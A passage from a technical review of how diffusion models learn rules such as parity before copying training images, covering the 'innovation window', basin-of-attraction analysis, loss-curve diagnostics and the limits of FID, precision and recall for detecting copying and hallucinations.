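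Early stopping cannot solve this problem in this experiment, because no stopping time gives mostly valid new samples. Before τ_mem, the samples are new but break the higher-level rules. After τ_mem, they follow the rules because they are copies of training data.

Urfin and colleagues found a similar problem with faces in their kernel experiments. For the smallest training sets, copying began before the generated images looked plausible.

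## When during training do generated samples start to obey a rule?

Stopping training before copying begins is useful only if the model has already learned the rules of its data. Wang and colleagues measured when models learn a rule and when they start copying in the same training runs. Their rule-learning time, τ_rule, is the first training step at which more than 90% of samples reliably obey the rule. Their memorisation time, τ_mem, is the first step at which more than 10% of samples are reliably exact copies. The innovation window is the period between these two steps, when most samples obey the rule without being copies.

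A model can also pass the 90% threshold by copying training images, since they all obey the rule. When testing different training settings, the researchers therefore discarded any τ_rule that came after τ_mem.

### The parity experiments

The main dataset consists of the 36-pixel parity images, in which every group of G pixels must contain an even number of black pixels. G takes every value from 2 to 36 that divides 36, and the training sets range from 1,024 to 65,536 images.

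Most experiments used a diffusion transformer called DiT-mini, with six layers and 16.5 million parameters. It treats each pixel as a separate unit, so its attention layers can link any two pixels directly. Training lasted one million steps with 256 images per step, so with a training set of 4,096 images, the model trained on each image about 62,500 times.

At intervals during training, the researchers generated 2,048 samples, rounded their pixels to black or white, and checked every group. They also looked for exact matches in the training set.

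A fixed 10% threshold for copying can fail when the set of valid images is small. With G = 2, there are only 262,144 valid images, so if a perfect model were trained on 65,536 of them, 25% of its samples would be copies. When estimating how τ_mem depends on the dataset, the researchers therefore added a perfect model's copy rate to the threshold, which raises it to 35% in this example.

### One run from start to finish

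One run trained DiT-mini on 4,096 images with G = 3. Each image has 12 groups with four valid patterns each, which gives about 16.8 million valid images. The training set contains one in 4,096 of these, and a random black-and-white image also has a one in 4,096 chance of obeying the rule. A high rate of valid new samples is therefore strong evidence that the model has learned the rule.

The samples changed mainly during three periods:

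| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 30 to 300 | Malformed samples become clear black-and-white images, most of which break the rule |
| 10,000 to 30,000 | Images that break the rule become valid new images |
| 500,000 to 1,000,000 | Some valid new images become copies |

Copying became noticeable at about 490,000 steps, so the innovation window covered most of the first half of training. The copy rate then rose slowly and had not levelled off when training ended.

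The researchers used the same 2,048 noise inputs and a deterministic sampler at every checkpoint, so they could follow each image through training and attribute any change in it to a change in the network. Nearly all the images switched from breaking the rule to obeying it at about the same time. Images switched to copying at different times, and some later switched back.

Late in training, an image that broke the rule usually obeyed it again at the next checkpoint, whereas copies tended to remain copies. Slightly more images changed from valid and new to copies than the other way round, so the copy rate rose slowly.

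The samples also became more similar to training images before they matched any exactly, which a copy rate based on exact matches does not detect. After about 100,000 steps, even the valid new samples began to differ from their nearest training image in fewer pixels. For a perfect model with G = 3 and 4,096 training images, that difference would most often be six pixels.

### How the basins of attraction change

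The basin of attraction of an image is the set of noisy inputs that the denoiser turns into that image. Wang and colleagues compared the basins of four images that differ in only two pixels of one group. If the group is white-white-white in a training image, for example, the four images are:

- the training image itself, with white-white-white
- a valid new image, with black-black-white
- two invalid images, with black-white-white and white-black-white

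At low noise, the best denoiser picks the nearest image it allows, so distances between images determine how far the training image's basin should extend. Let white be +1 and black be −1, and consider a point a fraction t of the way from the training image to the invalid image, black-white-white. Its squared distance is 4t² from the training image, 4(1 − t)² from the invalid image, and 4(1 − t)² + 4 from the valid new image.

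A denoiser that allows every black-and-white image switches to the invalid image at t = 1/2. If it allows only valid images, the first two distances that matter are 4t² and 4(1 − t)² + 4, which become equal at t = 1. The training image's basin then reaches all the way to the invalid image. The same reasoning gives the other entries in this table:

| What the denoiser has learned | Basin towards an invalid neighbour | Basin towards a valid new neighbour |
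|---|---|---|
| Pixels are black or white | Halfway | Halfway |
| The parity rule | All the way to the neighbour | Halfway |
| The individual training images | Past the neighbour | Past the neighbour |

The trained network went through these stages in the same order. At 14,000 steps, the four basins were about the same size. By 119,000 steps, the valid images' basins had expanded into much of the invalid images' basins, but the basins of the training image and the valid new image were still equal in size. At 492,000 steps, the training image's basin had spread into that of the valid new image. The denoiser could then turn a noisy input into the training image even when the input was closer to the new image.

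Learning the rule changes the basins around all valid images in a similar way, while copying requires a separate change around each training image. This may explain why samples start to obey the rule together but become copies one by one.

### Why some rule violations return

When the model in this run began copying training images, malformed and rule-breaking samples became slightly more common again. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a difference between noise levels. The network increasingly pulls samples towards training images at intermediate noise, but at low noise every black-and-white image still attracts nearby inputs, including images that break the rule, because the network can decide each pixel's colour from that pixel's value alone.

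A sample moving towards a training image can therefore get stuck on the way. For example, changing black-black-white to white-white-white one pixel at a time passes through an invalid pattern. If the noise becomes low at that point, the sampler completes the invalid image.

This explanation fits the observation that the late violations are short-lived, since a small change in the network could move a sample's path away from the trap. But the researchers inferred it from maps of the learned score and did not test it by changing the score at low noise.

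### What determines the length of the innovation window?

For DiT-mini, the rule-learning time depends strongly on the group size:

| Group size G | Valid patterns per group | Approximate τ_rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1,000 steps |
| 3 | 4 | 10,000 steps |
| 4 | 8 | 100,000 steps |
| 6 | 32 | 100,000 steps in successful runs |
| 9 or more | 256 or more | Not learned within 1,000,000 steps |

Wang and colleagues describe this as a roughly tenfold increase per extra pixel in a group. That pattern cannot continue to G = 6, because it would predict ten million steps. The value for G = 4 is also uncertain. *When rule learning breaks* (2025), an earlier version of the study by Wang, Finn and Liu, places the jump in accuracy within the first few thousand steps for all group sizes up to 4. Larger groups take longer to learn in both versions, but how much longer is unclear.

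The number of training images, N, has little effect on τ_rule. With G = 2 or 3, the learning curves for 1,024 and 65,536 images are almost identical. With G = 4 or 6, more data slightly delays rule learning.

The memorisation time shows the opposite pattern. It hardly depends on G, even when the model never learns the rule, but it grows a little faster than in proportion to N:

τ_mem ≈ 35 × N^1.14

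This formula comes from 34 runs and has an R² of 0.94. Separate fits for each group size give exponents between 1.05 and 1.25. All the main runs used batches of 256 images, so they cannot show whether τ_mem depends on the number of training steps or on how often the model trains on each image.

More data therefore lengthens the innovation window by delaying copying, while a harder rule shortens it by delaying rule learning. The case of G = 6 shows both effects:

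| Training images | τ_mem from the formula | Does DiT-mini learn the rule for G = 6? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 95,000 steps | No |
| 2,048 | 210,000 steps | No |
| 4,096 | 460,000 steps | In two of three runs |
| 8,192 | 1.0 million steps | Yes |
| 16,384 | 2.2 million steps | Yes |
| 65,536 | 11 million steps | In one of three runs |

With 1,024 images, copying starts at about the point where the model would otherwise learn the rule, so no time is left for rule learning. Wang and colleagues give the same explanation for 2,048 images, although the formula would leave some time in that case.

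Early copying cannot explain the two failures with 65,536 images, because the formula predicts that copying would start long after training ended. The random starting weights and the order of the training data probably matter when a rule is barely learnable. The learning rate also matters. With 4,096 images, models learned the rule for G = 6 earliest at a rate of 0.0001 and never learned it at 0.001 or above.

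The researchers suggest that models fail to learn rules with G of 9 or more because copying starts first. This is an extrapolation, since no run shows when a model would learn such a rule if copying did not interfere.

The same pattern appears with a different kind of rule in the artificial grammar of Favero and colleagues, where the model needs a large enough training set to learn all the rules before it starts to copy training examples.

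### Larger models learn and copy sooner

Wang and colleagues also trained a smaller model, DiT-nano (three layers, 2.2 million parameters), and a larger one, DiT-B (12 layers, about 130 million parameters). Larger models learned the rule sooner but also started to copy sooner, so they did not necessarily have a longer innovation window. DiT-nano produced almost no copies in a million steps. Even DiT-B did not learn the rule when G was 9 or more.

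That comparison changes both the width and the depth of the network, but *When rule learning breaks* compares networks of the same width with 3, 6 and 12 layers. With 4,096 training images, the 12-layer network learned the rule for G = 6 almost perfectly, and over half of its samples were valid and new. The 3- and 6-layer networks were reliable only up to G = 4. For the easier rules, the deeper networks were just as accurate at the end of training but produced more copies.

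The paper suggests that depth helps because a single attention layer mainly combines pixels in pairs, so a network needs several layers to build products of many pixels. But it also cites theoretical work in which one transformer layer can represent parity for any fixed G, so the difficulty seems to be finding the right weights through training, not representing the rule.

### New images made from familiar groups

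A model can obey the parity rule without learning parity in general. A training set of 4,096 images contains practically every valid group for G up to 12, so the model can produce valid new images by recombining groups it was trained on. Wang and colleagues call this combinatorial creativity, and it accounts for nearly all the valid new samples in their experiments.

Group sizes of 18 and 36 better test whether a model can apply parity to unfamiliar patterns. With G = 18, the 8,192 groups in the training images cover only about 6% of the 131,072 valid patterns. *When rule learning breaks* reports that the models generated familiar groups more often than a perfect model would. Only about half of the unfamiliar groups they generated had even parity, the rate expected by chance.

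The experiments therefore show that models can learn a small set of valid parts and combine them freely, but not that a model can learn parity from some patterns and apply it to others.

### Counts, Latin squares and Sudoku

Wang and colleagues found the same order of events with other rules. DiT-mini learned the counting rule, which fixes the number of white pixels, within 1,000 to 10,000 steps and began to copy much later. It learned faster when the count applied to each row separately, and slightly more slowly when the rule allowed several counts.

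Some of these rules have few valid images. For example, only 7,140 images contain exactly three white pixels, so 57% of the samples from a perfect model trained on 4,096 of them would be copies. The researchers therefore measured copying relative to the rate expected from a perfect model.

They also trained models on 6 × 6 Latin squares, in which each of six symbols appears once in every row and column, without Sudoku's additional rule that each symbol must appear once in every 2 × 3 block. When they required only the rows to be correct, the model learned the rule in about 1,000 steps. With the full Latin square rule, correct columns appeared much later than correct rows, and overall accuracy rose gradually and stayed further below 100% than with the simpler rules. The main difficulty was therefore satisfying several simple rules at once.

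The model reached high accuracy more reliably on Sudoku than on Latin squares, even though Sudoku has more constraints. It also copied more on Sudoku late in training. The paper does not explain the difference in accuracy.

A correct Latin square could still lie outside the population distribution, because the researchers made the training squares by shuffling the rows, columns and symbols of a regular starting pattern, which does not produce every Latin square. Checking rows and columns cannot show whether the model also learned this restriction.

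How the grids represented symbols affected copying. In one version, each cell held a number between −1 and 1, with neighbouring symbols only 0.4 apart. In another, each symbol had its own channel, which probably placed valid grids further apart. Copying was much rarer in the second version, and most of these runs ended before reaching τ_mem, so the number of training examples alone does not determine τ_mem. The researchers suggest that when the grids are far apart, a training grid's basin has to expand further to reach its neighbours.

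### The same test with a language-model architecture

Wang and colleagues repeated the parity experiments with GPT models, which generate the pixels one at a time and predict each from those before it. The GPT models also learned rules with G up to 6 before copying, but both events came much sooner than in diffusion models. For GPT-mini, which is similar in size to DiT-mini, the memorisation time was

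τ_mem ≈ 2.1 × N^0.97

With 4,096 images, this gives about 6,700 steps, compared with 460,000 for DiT-mini. GPT-mini's copy rate then rose to 100% within a few thousand steps.

The innovation window was also shorter. With G = 6 and 4,096 images, GPT-mini learned the rule after 2,000 to 20,000 steps, depending on the run, so copying could begin at about the same time. A moderate penalty on large weights delayed copying more than rule learning, which widened the window. The same kind of penalty did not strongly affect either time in DiT-mini.

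The researchers suggest that diffusion models are slower because they train on each image with different noise every time, whereas a GPT model trains repeatedly on the same sequences. They did not test this explanation separately.

### When a model learns the rule after fitting its training data

The order can reverse when a diffusion model has to generate the correct answer to an input. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) used images of the letters A to W to represent the numbers 0 to 22. The model received two letters and had to generate the letter for their sum, with the count returning to 0 after 22. The researchers trained it on 90% of the possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

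With one image per letter, the model soon gave the right answer for nearly all training pairs, but its accuracy on new pairs stayed near chance for a long time before rising abruptly to almost 100%. This delayed improvement is called grokking. In a harder version with 256 images of each letter, the model eventually reached 94% on new pairs, after the researchers gave it an extra layer that helped it recognise the letters before adding the numbers.

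If training had stopped when the model had fitted its training pairs, the model would not have learned the rule. Fitting pairs is different from copying images. With one image per letter, every correct answer matches a training image, even for a new pair, so the copy rate does not measure whether the model has learned to add.

The different task may also explain the different order. As in supervised learning, the training loss does not directly constrain the answer to an unseen pair, so a model can fit all its training pairs exactly and still learn to answer new ones correctly. A model that generates images without any input cannot fit its training images exactly and still generate correct new ones.

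Kim and colleagues also tested when the model applies the rule during sampling. They inserted a noisy image of a wrong letter partway through sampling and let the model continue. Early in sampling, the model could still change it to the correct letter, but from step 20 of 50 onwards it only made the wrong letter clearer. This is consistent with the explanation for why parity violations return, in which samples near an invalid image at low noise can no longer move away from it.

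### Why did another study find no valid new samples beyond chance?

In the parity and digit-sum experiments of Lu and colleagues, models either broke the rule or repeated training combinations, and produced no more valid new combinations than expected by chance. Wang and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, but the two studies used different rules, datasets and networks. Neither study tested which difference matters, so the following explanations are inferences from their methods.

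One likely reason is the number of symbols that the rule connects. Lu and colleagues applied parity to all 8 or 16 parentheses at once. DiT-mini was unreliable with groups of six and failed with groups of nine or more, so it might well have failed on the parentheses tasks too.

With a single group, a model also cannot create valid new images by recombining familiar groups. It has to apply parity to a complete pattern it has never seen. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that their models could do this, so the two studies agree on this point.

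The small training set, only 64 images, could explain the failure with eight parentheses. According to the formula for DiT-mini, copying would start at about 4,000 steps. Lu and colleagues used batches of 16 instead of 256, so the equivalent would be about 64,000 steps if what matters is how many times each image is used. Both figures are below the 100,000 steps that DiT-mini needed for groups of six. These estimates are rough because the formula comes from larger datasets and a different network.

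The number of symbols the rule connects is a more plausible cause of the failure with 16 parentheses than early copying, because that model had not memorised its dataset by the end of training.

The digit-sum task is harder to explain in this way, because a sum resembles the counting rules that DiT-mini learned quickly. However, the training set contained only 470 combinations of digits, and the model had to recognise handwritten digits before it could compare their sums. Either could have allowed the model to memorise combinations before it learned the rule.

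Lu and colleagues also trained a UNet on correctly nested brackets. Hallucinations began to decline after about 60,000 steps, and the model later generated valid sequences that were not in its training set. They attribute this success to strong correlations between the brackets, which parity lacks. Diffusion models can therefore produce valid new samples in at least some cases where a rule applies to the whole image.

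## What can loss curves reveal about invented structure?

Researchers who train a diffusion model usually plot two losses, one on the training examples and one on held-out examples. A gap between them means the model treats its training examples differently from other valid data, an early sign of copying. The gap does not show whether the model's new samples obey the rules of the data. To find out, Wang and colleagues add a third curve, the loss on examples that mostly break the rule.

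### What the usual two curves show

In their CelebA experiments, Bonnaire and colleagues measured the training and held-out losses at one low noise level, equivalent to σ ≈ 0.14. The two losses were almost identical at first, so the network's behaviour did not depend on which faces were in the training set. Later, the training loss kept falling while the held-out loss rose. This split happened before the network first produced copies of training images, and the time it took to appear was proportional to the number of training images. With 32,768 images, the two losses were still close after 11 million steps.

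Favero and colleagues found that training and held-out losses diverged at about the time copying began, for both CIFAR-10 images and text. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) found a similar link in experiments with mixtures of Gaussian clusters, where trained models had an unacceptable held-out loss only when they started to copy.

The held-out loss is less reliable without the training loss for comparison. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on small subsets of ImageNet. The held-out loss fell throughout training, even for models that ended up copying training images in more than 95% of their samples.

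Stopping training when the held-out loss is lowest can also be too late. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, trained pairs of models on separate sets of 1,024 CelebA faces and generated images from the same starting noise. The two models' images were most alike well before the held-out loss reached its minimum. Each model's images then moved towards its own training set while the loss was still falling. Fewer than one sample in 1,000 met the usual criterion for a copy, so this drift matters mainly when the training data are private.

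People outside the developer's organisation often cannot use these curves. As Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026) point out in *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, a released model is usually a single checkpoint without its training curves, and often without its training data.

### Why the gap misses hallucinations

Suppose a network has learned that every pixel in the parity images is black (−1) or white (+1), but has not learned the parity rule. Its best estimate for a pixel with noisy value y is tanh(y/σ²), as in the example with two training points. For a pixel with clean value x, the expected squared error is

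E[(tanh((x + σn)/σ²) − x)²]

where n is standard Gaussian noise. Swapping black and white changes the sign of the expression inside the square, which does not affect the result, so the error is the same for both colours.

Every black-and-white image therefore has the same loss, whether it is a training image, a valid new image or an image that breaks the rule. The gap between training and held-out loss is zero, but with 12 groups of three pixels, only one in 4,096 of the network's samples would follow the rule, and the rest would be hallucinations.

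Held-out loss falls when the network learns anything that images in the population have in common, including the fact that pixels are black or white, so a falling loss does not show whether the network invents structure either.

### A third curve for the rule

Wang and colleagues tested three curves on a DiT-mini run with groups of three pixels (G = 3) and 4,096 training images. At each checkpoint, they measured the denoising loss on three sets of 4,096 images: the training images, valid images outside the training set, and random black-and-white images. On average, only one image in the random set obeys the rule.

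| Training step | Training and held-out losses | Loss on random images | What the model generates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 | Equal | Equal to the other two | Clear images, most of which break the rule |
| 119,000 | Equal | Higher | Mostly valid new images |
| 492,000 | Training loss lower | Still higher | Mostly valid images, with copying under way |

These steps are checkpoints, so they only approximate when the curves separated. The random curve split off between the first two checkpoints. Both splits came before the corresponding τ_rule and τ_mem, which the researchers measured from generated samples. They explain that a change in the denoiser affects the loss immediately, whereas a sample depends on the denoiser's output along a whole sampling path. They suggest that future work could use the loss splits to define τ_rule and τ_mem.

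A single group of three pixels shows why the random curve separates. Take σ = 1 and suppose the noise happens to leave each pixel at its clean value. A network that processes each pixel separately estimates a white pixel as 0.76, with a squared error of 0.06. The exact denoiser for the parity rule also uses the other two pixels. In a valid group, they raise the estimate to 0.93 and reduce the error to 0.005. In an invalid group, they lower it to 0.33 and increase the error to 0.46. Learning the rule therefore makes the network better at restoring valid groups and worse at restoring invalid ones, which make up half the groups in random images.

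The third curve also shows whether a model that copies its training data had already learned the rule. The usual two curves show only a gap between training and held-out loss in either case. If the model learned the rule before it started copying, the held-out loss lies below the random loss. If it hasn't learned the rule, the held-out and random losses should stay together while the training loss falls below both. DiT-mini should show this second pattern for groups of nine or more, which it never learned.

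The test requires examples that are known to be invalid and that differ from valid ones only in breaking the rule. Random pixels would be a poor comparison for photographs of hands, because the third curve would separate as soon as the network learned that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Photographs of hands with the wrong number of fingers, taken in the same way as the training photographs, would be a better comparison, although the curve would still test only the number of fingers.

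A separation between the loss curves also does not measure the hallucination rate. In the parity run, some rule violations returned late in training even though the random curve was still separate.

### Why averaging over noise levels hides the signal

Wang and colleagues measured the losses at 50 noise levels, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from σ = 0.002 to σ = 80. The random curve separated from the others only at σ between about 0.1 and 2, and the training and held-out curves separated from each other only between about 0.2 and 2. The gap between training and held-out loss first opened at σ between 0.5 and 1, then spread to lower and higher noise levels.

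This range matches the distances between images. Changing one pixel moves an image a distance of 2. The nearest valid image usually differs by two pixels, a distance of 2√2 ≈ 2.8. As we saw with the exact denoiser for parity, the rule barely improves the estimates when the noise is much weaker or much stronger than this.

Averaging the loss over all 50 noise levels can hide a gap between held-out and training loss. About ten of the levels lie between σ = 0.2 and σ = 2, and 18 lie above 2, where the loss is close to its maximum of 36 per image. If the held-out loss exceeded the training loss by 1 at each of the ten middle levels and equalled it elsewhere, the average gap would be only 0.2, compared with an average loss of more than 10. Measuring at a single level can also miss such a gap, since all three curves coincide at σ = 0.05.

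The agreement at low noise comes from the trained network, not from the parity rule. An exact denoiser for the rule would change one pixel in every invalid group, however weak the noise, so its loss on random images would stay high. At low noise, the trained network instead restores each pixel separately, because its training inputs at that noise level almost never fall near an invalid image.

Averaging a GPT model's loss over pixel positions causes a similar problem. Wang and colleagues measured how well a GPT model predicted each pixel from those before it, using images with pixels in groups of six. When the model learned the rule, its losses on valid and random images separated at the last pixel of each group, which the previous five determine. Predicting that pixel perfectly reduces its loss from 0.69 to zero but lowers the average over all pixels by only 0.12.

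Memorisation produced a gap between training and held-out loss at all positions after about the 11th. The first 11 pixels can form 1,024 valid patterns, each shared by about four of the 4,096 training images. A few pixels later, the pattern often matches only one training image, which probably explains where the gap begins.

### The noise levels at which copying forms

A gap at intermediate noise does not prove that the model's behaviour there causes the copying. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, tested this by combining two models trained on CIFAR-10, one on 1,000 images and one on all 50,000. They generated 256 samples with one model but let the other take over for part of the noise range:

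| Noise levels handled by the other model | Copies when the 1,000-image model does the rest | Copies when the 50,000-image model does the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 0% |
| σ above 8.4 | 93.0% | 0% |
| σ from 0.14 to 8.4 | 0% | 92.2% |
| σ below 0.14 | 91.0% | 0% |

Whether the samples were copies depended on which model handled the intermediate range. This is much stronger evidence than a gap in the losses, because the researchers changed the denoiser and observed the effect on the samples.

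They also looked for copying at individual noise levels by adding noise to test images, denoising each one in a single step and checking whether the result was a copy of a training image. For the 1,000-image model, the copy rate peaked at about 26% for σ between 1.1 and 5.3 and fell almost to zero at very low noise. The exact minimiser for the same 1,000 images instead has a copy rate close to 100% for all σ below 0.3.

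Dodson and colleagues explain the intermediate range with two conditions. The first is that one training image must dominate the weighted average in the empirical score, which does not happen at high noise. The second is that noisy training images must cover enough of the space to affect the network's response to other inputs, which does not happen at low noise. Both conditions depend on the distances between images and the number of dimensions, so the range for CIFAR-10 may differ from the range for parity images.

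The researchers warn that the gap between training and test error does not definitively measure memorisation. A high error on a test image shows that the network restored it badly, but not that the network output a training image.

### Measuring the gap relative to the loss

The loss varies greatly with noise, so equal gaps at different levels can have very different meanings. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, divide the gap by the training loss:

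G(σ) = (L_val(σ) − L_train(σ)) / L_train(σ)

where L_val is the held-out loss. They measured this relative gap for models trained on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It was largest at intermediate noise and grew with longer training, larger models and smaller datasets. With enough training, the held-out loss at these levels also began to rise.

All the well-performing models they tested had such a gap, so a gap alone does not show that a model generates copies. The gap's size and growth are more informative than its presence.

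To explain why the gap disappears at both ends of the noise scale, Kaiser and Kollmann placed alternating training and held-out points on a circle. They then gave the exact minimiser D_emp an artificial error of size r:

D_r(x; σ) = (r²x + σ² D_emp(x; √(σ² + r²))) / (σ² + r²)

This formula mixes the noisy input x with the estimate that D_emp would give at a slightly higher noise level. If σ is a tenth of r, the input has a weight of 99%, so the output is almost the same as the input and the error is close to the added noise for both training and held-out points. At very high noise, the output is the average of the training points, which is about equally far from both kinds of point. At intermediate noise levels, the denoiser pulls inputs towards training points, which helps it restore those points but not the held-out points between them. Increasing r or placing more training points on the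 circle weakens this pull and reduces the gap between training and held-out error.

The gap also depends on the kind of model. When Kaiser and Kollmann divided CIFAR-10 into more classes and gave the model each image's class label, the gap grew and moved to higher noise levels. A noise range that works for one model may therefore miss part of the signal in another.

Splitting the losses by noise level does not always explain changes in a model's samples. In Marion and Wu's CIFAR-10 runs, sample quality improved, worsened and then improved again. They suspected this happened because the network learned large structures at high noise before fine details at low noise, but when they split the training and held-out losses by noise level, they found no meaningful pattern in either.

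### Loss curvature as a sign of copying

Sule and colleagues propose a measure based on how sharply the loss changes around an image. Let ℓ(x) be the denoising loss for a clean image x, averaged over noise. Its second derivatives with respect to the pixel values form a matrix, the Hessian, and the curvature is the sum of its squared entries:

Curv(x) = ‖∇²ℓ(x)‖²_F

For example, a loss of (3u² + 4v²)/2 in two coordinates u and v has a curvature of 3² + 4² = 25. Two images can have the same loss but very different curvature if the loss rises steeply around one and gently around the other. Computing the curvature does not require generating any samples, whereas measuring each copy rate took 10,000.

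One model was trained on 128 CelebA faces and another on 10,240. In both, the average curvature around training images rose before copying increased, so the rise alone did not show when copying began. The curvature around held-out images followed the training curvature at first, then separated from it when copying began to accelerate, at about 1,000 steps with 128 faces and 100,000 steps with 10,240.

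The results on ImageNet were less clear. The appendix to the paper gives these copy rates:

| Training images | First copies | Copy rate later in training |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,000 steps | 99.8% at 150,000 steps |
| 256 | 5,000 steps | 95.5% at 200,000 steps |
| 512 | 7,000 steps | 85.0% at 2 million steps |
| 1,024 | 20,000 steps | 19.9% at 2 million steps |
| 2,048 | 100,000 steps | 0.57% at its peak |
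| 4,096 | Three isolated copies at 500,000 steps | No sustained copying |

This conflicts with the main text, which reports that every model except the one trained on 4,096 images reached 100% by about a million steps.

Sule and colleagues suggest stopping training when the relative difference between training and held-out curvature peaks, at around 100,000 steps. By then, the 128-image model had been copying for about 97,000 steps, while the 2,048-image model had produced only two copies in 10,000 samples. The peak is therefore a poor guide to when copying begins, and the researchers acknowledge that copying is already widespread by then. The point where the difference first exceeds a threshold could serve as an earlier warning to stop, but someone would have to choose the threshold.

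In the CelebA model trained on 128 faces, an image's curvature also did not predict how often the model copied it in its samples.

Verma and colleagues found an earlier sign of memorisation in the score. They measured how consistently the score points inward around an image, which indicates whether the network pulls nearby inputs towards that image. On CelebA, the values for training and held-out images separated before the first copies appeared. The training time before they separated was proportional to the size of the training set. This comparison still requires access to the training images.

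Neither comparison can detect a hallucination, for the same reason that the usual two loss curves cannot. A network that restores each pixel separately has the same curvature around every black-and-white image, and its score points inward equally strongly around each. Detecting that it has missed the parity rule would again require comparing valid images with invalid ones.

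## What can sample quality over training reveal?

Loss curves show how well a network restores noisy images, but not what it generates from pure noise. Researchers therefore also generate samples at intervals during training and compare them with real images. Most scores for this comparison combine several kinds of error in one number, so a worse score can have more than one cause.

### What each measure responds to

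Like FID, the other standard measures compare image-recognition features. FID treats the features of each set of images as a Gaussian distribution. If the real and generated features have means m_r and m_g and covariance matrices C_r and C_g, then

FID = ‖m_r − m_g‖² + Tr(C_r + C_g − 2(C_r C_g)^(1/2))

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, this is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. FID responds to hallucinations only if they change the mean or covariance of the features. It hardly responds to copying, because copies of a large training set have nearly the right mean and covariance.

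The sliced Wasserstein distance compares the full shapes of the real and generated feature distributions. It projects all features onto a random direction, sorts the real and generated values, pairs them in order and averages the differences, then repeats this for many directions. The distance can respond to hallucinations that FID misses, but copies of a large training set also score well.

Precision and recall separate two kinds of error. In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) draw a sphere around the features of each real image, reaching to its third-nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images whose features fall inside at least one of these spheres. Recall is the share of real images whose features fall inside at least one sphere drawn the same way around generated images. Hallucinations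 lower precision if their features lie outside all the spheres around real images. Copying training images does not lower precision, and it lowers recall only if the copies cover too little of the population.

Copy detection only separates copies from other samples, so valid new samples and hallucinations both count as "not a copy". Marion and Wu, for example, compare SSCD features, which come from a network trained to recognise copies of images, and count a sample as a copy if its cosine similarity to any training image exceeds 0.6. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) reports that the scores from two other proposed tests for copying, including the one by Meehan and colleagues, respond more to image quality and lost variety than to copying.

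A population with two equally likely clusters, at −1 and +1, shows how the quality measures differ. The clusters are too narrow for their width to affect the results.

| Model's output | Wasserstein distance | Fréchet distance | Precision | Recall | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half at −1, half at +1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| A quarter at −1, the rest at +1 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
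| Everything at +1 | 1 | 2 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| A quarter at −1, half at 0, a quarter at +1 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| A Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 | 0.54 | 0 | Near 0% | 100% | Nearly 100% |

The first row describes both a perfect model and one that copies a large training set. The second and fourth models have the same Wasserstein distance, but only the fourth hallucinates. The Fréchet distance, used in FID, is three times as large for the model with the wrong proportions as for the one that puts half its samples in the gap. It is zero for the Gaussian model, although nearly all of its samples are hallucinations. Precision detects both hallucinating models, but even combined with recall, it does not detect the wrong proportions.

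With images, the result also depends on the features used to compute the score. In Fu and colleagues' experiments on generated hands, perceptual scores such as FID correlated strongly with the share of badly deformed hands but only weakly with the share of clear hands that had the wrong number of fingers. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that FID can match human judgement poorly, particularly on datasets, such as faces, that differ from the ImageNet photographs used to train its feature extractor.

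Models with similar FIDs can also differ greatly in sample quality. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared versions of StyleGAN, a face generator that does not use diffusion. Two versions had similar FIDs, although one generated good faces with limited variety and the other generated faces that were nearly all poor.

Hallucinations can even make a model look more varied. An isolated generated image has a large sphere, which may cover real images that the model never generates. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) gives an extreme example, a generated set of two images copied from opposite ends of the training data. Each image's sphere reaches the other image, so together the spheres cover the data, and precision and recall are both perfect. This would not work with the usual 50,000 samples, because repeated copies would have spheres of zero size. A milder version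 of this effect occurs in practice. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that removing hallucinated samples lowered two diversity scores on hands and faces, even though the correct samples were as varied as those of other methods.

### Why comparing with test data does not expose copying

A natural way to look for copying is to calculate FID twice, once against the training images and once against test images. Marion and Wu explain why the two results are nearly the same. Let G be the generated images, T the training images and V the test images, and let d be the sliced Wasserstein distance or the square root of FID. The triangle inequality gives

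|d(G, T) − d(G, V)| ≤ d(T, V)

The training and test images come from the same population, so d(T, V) is small if both sets are large. The distances d(G, T) and d(G, V) must then be close, whatever the model generates. If a model reproduces its whole training set, d(G, T) is zero and d(G, V) equals d(T, V). A new set of real photographs, as large as the training set, would typically get the same score against the test set.

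In a training set of 2,048 examples of a single Gaussian feature with variance 1, the mean and standard deviation differ slightly from those of the population. A model that copies the whole set therefore has a Fréchet distance of zero from the training data and about 0.0007 from a very large test set. A model whose mean is off by 0.5 has a distance of about 0.25 from both. The difference due to copying is too small to notice next to this error.

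This argument is weaker for small training sets, which may be far from the test set. In *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026) trained models on between 10 and 100,000 ImageNet images. Among the models that copied their training images, FID improved as the training set grew, because a larger set of copies covers more of the population.

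A model that copies extensively from its training data can therefore still have a good FID. *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021), a study of a large competition for generative models, found that entries with better FIDs tended to copy more.

### The curves that Marion and Wu expected and found

Marion and Wu trained UNets with 3 to 201 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. During training, they recorded the training and test losses, the share of generated images that were copies, FID and the sliced Wasserstein distance. They compared the generated images with both the training images and 5,120 test images.

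Before running the experiments, they drew the curves they expected from earlier research. The two losses would fall together until τ_mem, then separate as copying began. FID and the sliced Wasserstein distance would improve at first, then worsen once the model began to copy.

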